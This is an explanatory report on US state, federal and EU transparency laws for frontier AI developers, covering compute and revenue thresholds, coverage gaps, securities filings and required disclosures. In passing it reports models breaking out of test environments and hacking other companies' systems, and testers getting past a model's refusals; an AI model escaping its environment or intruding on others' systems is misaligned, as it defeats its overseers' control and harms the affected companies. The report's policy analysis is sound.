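# Mandatory Transparency for AI Developers and the Risk of Speeding Up AI Capabilities

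## Background: what transparency laws ask of AI developers

A transparency mandate legally requires the developer of an AI model to disclose specified information about the model to the public, a government or an approved third party. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws for the companies that build the most capable models. The European Union imposes similar duties as part of its broader AI Act, and several bills are before the US Congress. The American laws deal mainly with severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that act outside their developers' control.

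These laws respond to a gap in knowledge between AI developers and outsiders. A developer tests a new model, sees the failures and decides which to write down, while outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. These are advocacy groups that wanted a law, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which took no position on any bill, also found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry.

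A company's rivals can also read its disclosures. A regulator may want to know whether a model can do AI research on its own and how the company found out, and a competing laboratory would want to know the same things. People disagree about whether such disclosures help anyone build stronger models sooner, and by how much.

### The basic terms

The models in question are very large neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers: computers work through enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights again and again as the model's predictions improve. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations that this takes. (The usual abbreviation, FLOP, invites confusion with FLOPS, a speed in operations per second. The laws count the total.)

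A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable in existence. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the US state laws use compute as a proxy and set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second (about the rated speed of Nvidia's H100), would take just under four months at full speed to reach that total.

These laws rely mainly on two kinds of document. A safety framework is a published, company-wide account of how a developer assesses severe risks, what it does about them and who decides. A transparency report, which companies usually call a model card or system card, accompanies a particular model and states its uses, limits, test results and safeguards. For example, a framework might commit a company to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, and each model's transparency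 report would give the results.

This report also distinguishes risk information from method information. Risk information covers what a model can do, how it fails and how the developer safeguards it. Method information covers how the developer built it, including the algorithms, the training recipe and the data. For example, the fact that a model can find unknown flaws in software is risk information, as is the fact that testers got past its refusals within a day. The mixture of data that made it so good at finding flaws is method information.

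Risk information and method information overlap somewhat. A careful account of a dangerous-capability test will often explain how the testers got the best performance out of the model, which may teach a reader how to get more out of other models. The category that matters for the question of speed is capability-accelerating information, which lets its recipient reach a given level of AI capability sooner than it otherwise would. Method information is the obvious candidate, and much of the argument is about whether risk information ever qualifies.

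### What a transparency mandate is not

People also use "transparency" to mean several other things, which causes some harmful confusion in this debate. One is the open release of a model's weights, which lets anyone run, study and modify the model. The frontier laws do not require open release, and if anything they push against it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, found that nearly all of them call for security measures such as protecting the weights from theft. Open release also doesn't guarantee disclosure, since a company can give away its weights while saying almost nothing about the tests it ran.

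Explainability is also different from the transparency these laws require. It means being able to say why a model gave a particular answer, which researchers can so far do only in part. A developer could publish everything a transparency law requires even if nobody can explain the model's individual outputs.

Rules of conduct govern what a developer does, such as holding back a model that fails a test, building in a way to shut it down, or taking reasonable care. The line between these rules and disclosure rules is blurry. If a law makes a company publish its safety framework and then penalizes the company for departing from it, the framework becomes a rule of conduct, though one that the company wrote for itself. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, counts this in favor of mandated transparency. It argues that the technology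 changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and that disclosure at least holds developers to their own commitments.

### How promises became statutes

AI companies first made promises about transparency. In 2023, leading developers told the Biden White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases." The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each signatory, of which CSIS counts 20, agreed to write and publish a framework for handling severe risks.

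Nobody could enforce either promise, and the first was vague about timing. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any results from its safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, criticized both companies but conceded that Google may not have broken its promise, because the White House commitments do not specifically require the report to be released with the model.

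That defense supports the case for a statute. For those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Whether or not it had, a promise is a poor check on a company if the company can keep it while outsiders are left unable to tell.

California had by then considered a stricter bill. SB 1047, by state Senator Scott Wiener, would have put duties on developers, companies that supply computing power, and auditors. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a provision known as the kill switch. Much of the industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. That month he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do.

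The study came out on June 17, 2025, as the California Report. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the science of testing AI models is immature and that some of the possible harms are severe and perhaps irreversible, so a government that waits for observed damage may wait too long. They say it should also use evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. But AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have no settled norm of publishing it, so an early aim of the law should be to make evidence public.

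Bommasani and colleagues called the approach "trust but verify." It lets companies, which have the expertise, describe their own systems and practices under clear public standards. Independent checks come from outside evaluators with legal protection for their work, employees who can report wrongdoing safely, and a system for collecting reports of harm after release. Bommasani and colleagues cited cases from consumer products and energy in which regulators had relied on industry's knowledge and also needed ways to check it.

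They list competition, alongside accountability and public trust, among the things that transparency can advance. Someone who fears a race between laboratories might see increased competition as a drawback.

California's legislature took up much of this approach, and Newsom signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, describes its purpose as easing an "evidence dilemma," in which legislators may entrench bad policy if they write rules too early and may leave society exposed if they wait too long. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence that later rules will need. This only works if the evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it, and Ziosi accepts that the law should not be the final policy, particularly if AI systems come to do AI research themselves.

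New York and Illinois followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before a federal draft appeared in early June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By September 1, the law firm Morrison Foerster was treating all three states' measures as law in a note to clients, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

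According to CSIS, the most demanding bills failed, and the ones that passed were modest and resembled what the industry was already doing. A law that makes existing practice mandatory may add less new information than its length suggests. This limits the concern about speed, since the law could help rivals only through information that a company would not have published anyway.

### Laws and bills as of early December 2026

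The EU's Code of Practice, in the first row below, is voluntary and sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Instrument | Main dates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The EU enacted the Act in June 2024; the Code followed in July 2025 | In force. The European Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026 |
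| California SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Hochul signed it in December 2025; amendments followed in early 2026 | Enacted; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature passed it by early June 2026 | Enacted by September 1, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House, H.R. 9925) | Sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026; Rep. Lori Trahan revised it in November | Pending |
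| SAFE AI Act (US House) | Sponsors released an outline on November 19, 2026, and a draft text on December 2 | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | Sen. Adam Schiff announced it in the week of December 4, 2026 | Pending |

The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to the legislation database LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The text of the SAFE AI Act is only days old, and Targeted News Service carried the sponsors' announcement.

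### Should federal law displace state law?

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause in the statute, or courts can infer preemption from a conflict between the two laws. A federal AI law could therefore set minimum requirements that states may exceed, or it could bar states from requiring more.

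States passed AI laws while many federal officials were trying to stop them. In 2025 Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state rules, as CSIS recounts.

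In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious bipartisan draft in the House, the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, warned that the draft's wording could preempt the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

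In July the two introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would preempt state laws only on the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal rules address, and would leave alone state laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the earlier draft, then backed the bill.

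This was a real concession to people worried about those other laws, but it seems to have offered little to defenders of the frontier laws, because those laws are about catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The state laws use similar thresholds.

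Senate negotiators tried a different bargain. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies urged Congress in their letter to set a strong floor and not to trade away strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

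Since then, the federal bills have left more room for state law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, a California Democrat, calling the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling." Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, made the same point about her own state. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and noted that none of them would preempt stronger state laws. It called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

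Beyond requiring transparency, each of the same three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a program for evaluating advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. The incidents of 2026 probably explain much of the change. Jacobs pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

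The argument for a ceiling is that it would make the rules uniform. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the act's original sponsors promised one national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. This argument is strong for AI law in general, since states have introduced hundreds of AI bills, but weaker for frontier models. Only three states have frontier-model laws, the laws resemble one another, and the companies they mainly affect can afford lawyers to handle the differences. Those differences still matter, especially the independent audits that only Illinois requires.

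The state laws also let developers meet some requirements by following a federal rule instead. As Morrison Foerster explains, a state agency first designates a federal rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal rule, after which complying with that rule counts as complying with the state's, and breaking it violates state law. In California and New York this covers only the reporting of serious safety incidents, while Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and audits. These clauses reduce duplicated work, and the state keeps control because it decides which federal rules qualify. They also weaken the case for a court to find implied preemption, but they would not protect the state laws from a federal statute that expressly preempted them.

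The choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling also affects how much rivals learn. Once a company publishes a safety framework to comply with California law, competitors in New York or Beijing can read it too. Under a federal floor, the state that requires the most public detail therefore determines how much is disclosed everywhere, whereas under a federal ceiling Congress would decide. Confidential reports to a state agency do not reach rivals unless someone leaks them.

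## Who must disclose: private companies, listed companies and public bodies

A transparency mandate must specify which developers it covers. Legislators have tried four criteria, each of which misses some developers: the computing power used to develop a model, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI, and a regulator's judgment about a particular model.

California's SB 53 uses both computing power and revenue to decide what a developer must disclose. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces from the official record, anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Frontier developers have basic duties, such as posting a short factual report with each release and telling the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before,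 must also publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, which stops a company from avoiding these duties by moving its AI work to a subsidiary with little revenue. Fines for breaking either set of rules apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skips its report seems to risk little.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York now uses the same two figures. Illinois also uses them in SB 315. New York's test was originally based on spending. The version that Governor Hochul signed covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*, a legal briefing from before the amendments.

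In July 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offered legislators a model law that would cover a company based on either its revenue or its spending. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require a company to meet both tests, with revenue and spending totaled over the previous three years. It would also create a third tier of "very large" developers, which would have to hire government-licensed verifiers.

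| Law or proposal | Models | Developers with the fuller duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Every developer of such a model |
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk tier) | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Every provider of such a model, whatever its revenue |
| Anthropic's proposal (July 2025) | The most capable models | About $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual spending |
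| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | More than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or a distilled model costing more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent on training compute |
| California SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

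The European rules apply to individual models. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must provide some documentation, and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk," which brings heavier duties. The American laws identify developers by their models but place most of the duties on the company. A company-wide rule can cover what happens between releases, such as how staff use an unreleased model. It also relies on figures that accountants already produce. But revenue measures commercial success, which is a loose guide to danger. Spending is a better guide to who can build a frontier model, though it is harder to define. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a company's safety work would push it toward the threshold.

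Fixed thresholds also go out of date. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given capability, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers exceed it. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, though the legislature would still have to act on them. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The FRONTIER Act lets a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. That is odd, because the bill also requires the official to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

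### Hard cases

Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token (a fragment of text, usually a short word or part of one). A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 4.2 × 10^24 operations. That is about 4% of the American threshold and less than half the European one, however capable the stronger model is.

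The original RAISE Act dealt with this by covering distilled models directly, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version left them out. SB 53 has no such rule. If a large frontier developer distills its own flagship into a smaller product, the small model needs no transparency report of its own, though the company remains covered. An independent company that distills someone else's model falls outside the law. The EU helps a little by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but it doesn't count the computation used to train the teacher model. Its better tool is designation, which lets the Commission place a smaller model in the systemic-risk tier because of its capabilities or reach. This is the only rule in the table that could cover a cheap, dangerous model without a finding about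 where its training data came from.

Under the state laws, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train the most capable model in the world and still not count as large. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 while planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act considers spending as well, but it requires revenue *and* spending, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and earns nothing stays in the bottom tier. Legislators could close this gap by changing "and" to "or," the wording in Anthropic's proposal.

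This gap gets worse if the laboratory never releases its model. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer makes the model available to third parties, and giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate it doesn't count. A large developer still has to address internal use in its framework and send summaries of its assessments to the state. A developer with no revenue or customers doesn't have to produce a framework, summaries or a transparency report. It only has to report incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, and its employees have whistleblower protection. European law is less clear. Its duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, but under a recital in the AI Act, systemic-risk models should always be subject to them.

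Whether universities must disclose is mostly a theoretical question for now, because few organizations can pay for 10^26 operations. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, the state's shared academic computing project. California's SB 53 has no such exemption and counts all revenue, including tuition and hospital income, so the University of California's revenue is many times the $500 million threshold. If the university is a "person" under the statute, it would become a large frontier developer on the day it began a big enough training run. SB 53 also proposes a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to be housed at the university if possible. An organization wouldn't become a developer by providing the cluster, but it could by training a model on it.

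The EU exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. This protects academic work with little downside as long as the model stays in the laboratory. A blanket exemption for universities would be riskier, because a company could place its largest training runs with an academic partner. New York limits its exemption to institutions "engaged in academic research," and courts would have to decide how much commercial funding the phrase allows.

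One problem with foreign developers that publish their weights is that their models may use too little computation in training to reach the thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3, its open-weight model of December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion weights active at a time. The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below every threshold in the table. Later models may have used far more, but outsiders would have to rely on the developer's own figures to know.

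The other problem is jurisdiction. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState thinks this limit could help the law survive a claim that it burdens interstate commerce. The FRONTIER Act would cover entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce. Either could in principle apply to a Chinese developer with American users. In practice, a state attorney general has little power over a company with no office or assets in the country, and the duties don't pass to the American cloud companies that host its weights, because they did not train the model. The EU requires foreign providers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in the Union, which at least gives regulators a contact, but an open-weight developer with no European business could still ignore the requirement.

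These gaps matter for the worry that disclosure helps rivals, because most of the information the laws make public comes from a few commercially successful American companies. Developers the laws don't cover can read all of it without publishing anything in return.

### Government laboratories and defense work

The American laws seem to be aimed at companies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model. New York uses the same word, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. SB 53 doesn't define "person," and American courts often presume that the word excludes the government. The US Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in *Return Mail* (2019), and California's Supreme Court held in *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006) that public school districts were not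 "persons" under the state's False Claims Act. A public university might escape SB 53 the same way, though nobody has tested this in court. California's lack of a university exemption may therefore matter less than it seems.

Federal laboratories are better protected from state law, because the Constitution bars states from regulating federal operations unless Congress consents. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and although they are "persons," they can share some of the federal government's immunity. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, could cover federal laboratories but probably doesn't. It applies to models that developers make available or use in interstate or foreign commerce, and its upper tiers require revenue, which an agency funded by appropriations doesn't have in the ordinary sense.

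Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from catastrophic risk. A company that sells a model to the Pentagon therefore doesn't have to assess the risk of harm from lawful military use, but it is still a frontier developer and must still publish its framework and report on its commercial models. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a defense contract could override a disclosure duty.

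The FRONTIER Act is more careful about confidential deployments. A developer that supplies a model under security or national-security obligations may delay the public report until it deploys the model without those obligations, but only if it gives the report to the Commerce Department by the time of the confidential deployment. The public might never see the report, but a regulator outside the agency using the model would have it, which is more disclosure than a full exemption would provide.

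The EU AI Act expressly includes public authorities and agencies in its definition of a provider, so a European government laboratory that put a large model on the market would have the same duties as a company. The Act exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whoever builds it. Most frontier models are general-purpose, so one that also has civilian users is still covered.

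Other laws cover public bodies, but they mostly require different information. A December 2020 executive order requires federal agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, except for defense and national-security systems. Congress added a similar requirement in the Advancing American AI Act in 2022. California has its own inventory of high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, buy or develop. An inventory can show that an agency screens benefit claims with a model, but it won't include the results of testing whether a model can help someone work with pathogens.

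An agency can demand more disclosure through procurement by refusing to buy a model unless the seller hands over its safety tests. The FRONTIER Act's exception for state purchasing rules would let states do this, according to *Section-by-Section Summary*, a guide to the bill on Representative Trahan's website. Procurement conditions apply only to sellers, so they don't cover models the government builds for itself.

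For such a model, outsiders would have to rely on general oversight of government. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold classified material and trade secrets, and the requester has to know roughly what to ask for. Congressional committees can demand classified briefings and cut budgets. Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, can audit secret programs, but their independence depends on the president. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. These bodies have broader powers than any AI regulator in the state laws, but general oversight doesn't give anyone a standing duty to test a model for particular dangers and record the result.

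Government developers should arguably have the same disclosure duties as companies, because a model that escapes its operators is just as dangerous if a government trained it. Governments can also classify their failures, and they have no customers or shareholders to question them. If the US government ever moved frontier development into a national project, most of the disclosures that state laws require would stop just as the stakes rose. Unequal duties would also give companies a reason to move sensitive work into government contracts.

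The main argument against requiring public bodies to disclose is that a public account of what a military model can do, and where it fails, would help adversaries. Fining public bodies would also make little sense, because it would only move public money from one account to another. These are good objections to publishing and to fines, but they don't justify skipping the assessment. A defense laboratory could do the same tests and write the same reports as a company, then send the results to cleared readers such as the congressional intelligence committees and an inspector general. None of the American laws and bills described here requires this, and the gap will matter more if governments start training frontier models themselves. As far as is publicly known, no American agency has yet trained one.

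### Companies with listed shares

Securities law separately requires disclosure from AI developers, whether or not legislators have AI in mind. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement (Form S-1 in the United States) describing its business, finances and risks. Once listed, it must file annual and quarterly reports and promptly report certain major events. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have done this for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, and OpenAI may follow next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic filed its Form S-1 in October, ahead of a listing planned for November.

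The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to register with the Commerce Department and name its owners. A private company would list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has sold one in the past five years, whereas a listed company would name only holders of 50% or more. The difference makes some sense, because securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company to identify themselves.

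The central idea in securities law is materiality. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important." For events that may never happen, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) made materiality depend on both the probability of the event and its size. On that reasoning, a 2% chance of an accident costing the company $50 billion deserves about as much attention as a certain loss of $1 billion. But a company has no general duty to disclose every material fact. It must disclose what the rules for a given form require, along with any facts needed to keep its statements from being misleading.

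Securities disclosure rules protect investors, so harm to anyone else counts only insofar as the company would pay for it through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. SB 53 takes almost the opposite approach, expressly excluding a fall in share value from the damage that makes a risk catastrophic. The focus on investors shows in Anthropic's S-1, where the company warned that its models might advance faster than its safeguards, making accidents, "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic's risk factors include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

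Anthropic's IPO filing drew criticism despite its length. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that AI needs a second prospectus covering risks to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company downplayed the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Mowshowitz also read the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop," meaning that AI would build better AI, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

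The most informative passage for outsiders concerned how quickly that was happening. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. It must also be plausible that AI doing research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

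Anthropic rewrote its account of this in the space of two weeks:

- On October 26, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward.
- On November 2, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it admitted that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a line that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, picked out from an amendment otherwise mostly about third-quarter finances.
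- On November 10, as Zinner recounts, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace and its expectations for later models, not by the performance of its current ones. It dropped an earlier sentence that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the November 9 system card for its newest model, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the system card assessed a single model while the other statement was about the company's trajectory. But someone who read only the safety documents would have missed the larger finding. SB 53 doesn't obviously require such an announcement to be public, since companies send its required summaries of risk from internal use to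 the state in confidence. In this case, the public got important safety information through a law for investors that it probably would not have got through the AI-specific law.

The evidence behind the finding was much thinner. The filing doesn't give the expected size of the acceleration or identify the future models Anthropic had in mind. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, provided some outside evidence. On November 5 it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). However, Anthropic had made METR leave out forecasts for future models, among other things, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Readers would have needed those forecasts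 to judge a finding based on expectations.

Investors who lose money because of a false registration statement can sue the company, whereas only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. But the government does not certify that a prospectus is true, and the cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on its accuracy. Disclosure is also timed to the sale of shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the commission, and the public first saw the risk factors almost five months later. A laboratory that raises all its money privately never has to file a public prospectus.

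## What must be disclosed about released and internal models

Securities disclosure depends on what a reasonable investor would want to know, whereas the AI-specific laws name particular documents and list what they must contain. These lists are nearly identical in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The laws differ mainly in timing. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, but it doesn't require companies to have a safety framework until January 1, 2028, a year later than in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

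The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice covers models in the systemic-risk tier, and another chapter covers documentation for general-purpose models of every size. A US House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, write disclosure rules for widely used or highly capable models and decide which items companies must publish and which they only submit. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who leads the bill, wants to avoid both Europe's "heavy-touch" approach and "the Wild West," according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*.

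| Subject | California, New York, Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | H.R. 8094 (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one on ten topics and review it yearly | Developers adopt one with risk tiers, planned safeguards and forecasts | None, but companies describe how they follow a federal standard or their own model specification |
| Transparency report | Basic facts from every frontier developer; large ones add risk summaries | Model documentation, plus a Model Report for systemic-risk models | Purposes, limits, past edits, languages, benchmark results |
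| Risk assessment | Summaries of whatever the company's framework calls for | A full assessment before release, with lighter tests along the way | Precautions in 12 sensitive areas |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois); 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Monitoring and response procedures only |
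| Training data and compute | Nothing | Both, in the model documentation | Data sources, size and composition; compute for training and operation |
| Security | How the company protects unreleased weights | Cyber and physical security measures | Nothing on protecting weights |

### Frameworks and transparency reports

A safety framework lets outsiders see what a company has promised and what test result would make it hold a model back. The state laws require the framework to cover the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its internal governance and six other topics, but they let the company set the thresholds. California and Illinois require only a description of how a developer "approaches" each topic, which a few vague paragraphs might satisfy. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. A company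 that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it loosens a promise and what reason it gives.

Unlike the American frameworks, the European framework includes a forecast. For each risk with defined tiers, the developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the developer has to explain its assumptions. The forecast could be very useful to a government that needs a year to prepare for a model that can help make pathogens. It would also interest a competitor, but the developer's duty is to give the framework to the Commission's AI Office.

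Each transparency report covers a particular model and must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A product page would cover most of this. Only large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. The report must come out before or with the model, so Google could no longer publish test results weeks late, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which would make companies easier to compare if they all used the same format, but the statute doesn't specify one.

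Under the EU Code, a Model Report must also describe how the developer intends the model to behave. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, this description covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. A regulator who sees a model help with something dangerous can use the description to tell whether the training failed or the company never intended the model to refuse.

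H.R. 8094 covers a wider range of risks than the three state laws, which cover only catastrophic ones. Companies would report their precautions in 12 areas, including weapons, cybersecurity, medical questions, elections, lending and hiring. Someone who wants to know whether a model gives safe medical advice would learn more from this bill than from all three state laws combined.

### Test results before and after safeguards

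The state laws do not prescribe any tests. A large developer must summarize the assessments its own framework calls for, so a company whose framework calls for few can disclose little and still comply. The EU Code at least prescribes a process. The developer must identify the systemic risks, analyze each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It must do all this before putting the model on the market, and run lighter tests at set points during development.

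In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, written for the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report both how dangerous a model is before they add safeguards and how well the safeguards work. Even a thorough summary can mislead if it leaves out one of these. They found that most companies reported only one. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3.5 that rarely refused, but did not publish results for the version with its safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the finished product. OpenAI had published both kinds of results for its o1 model.

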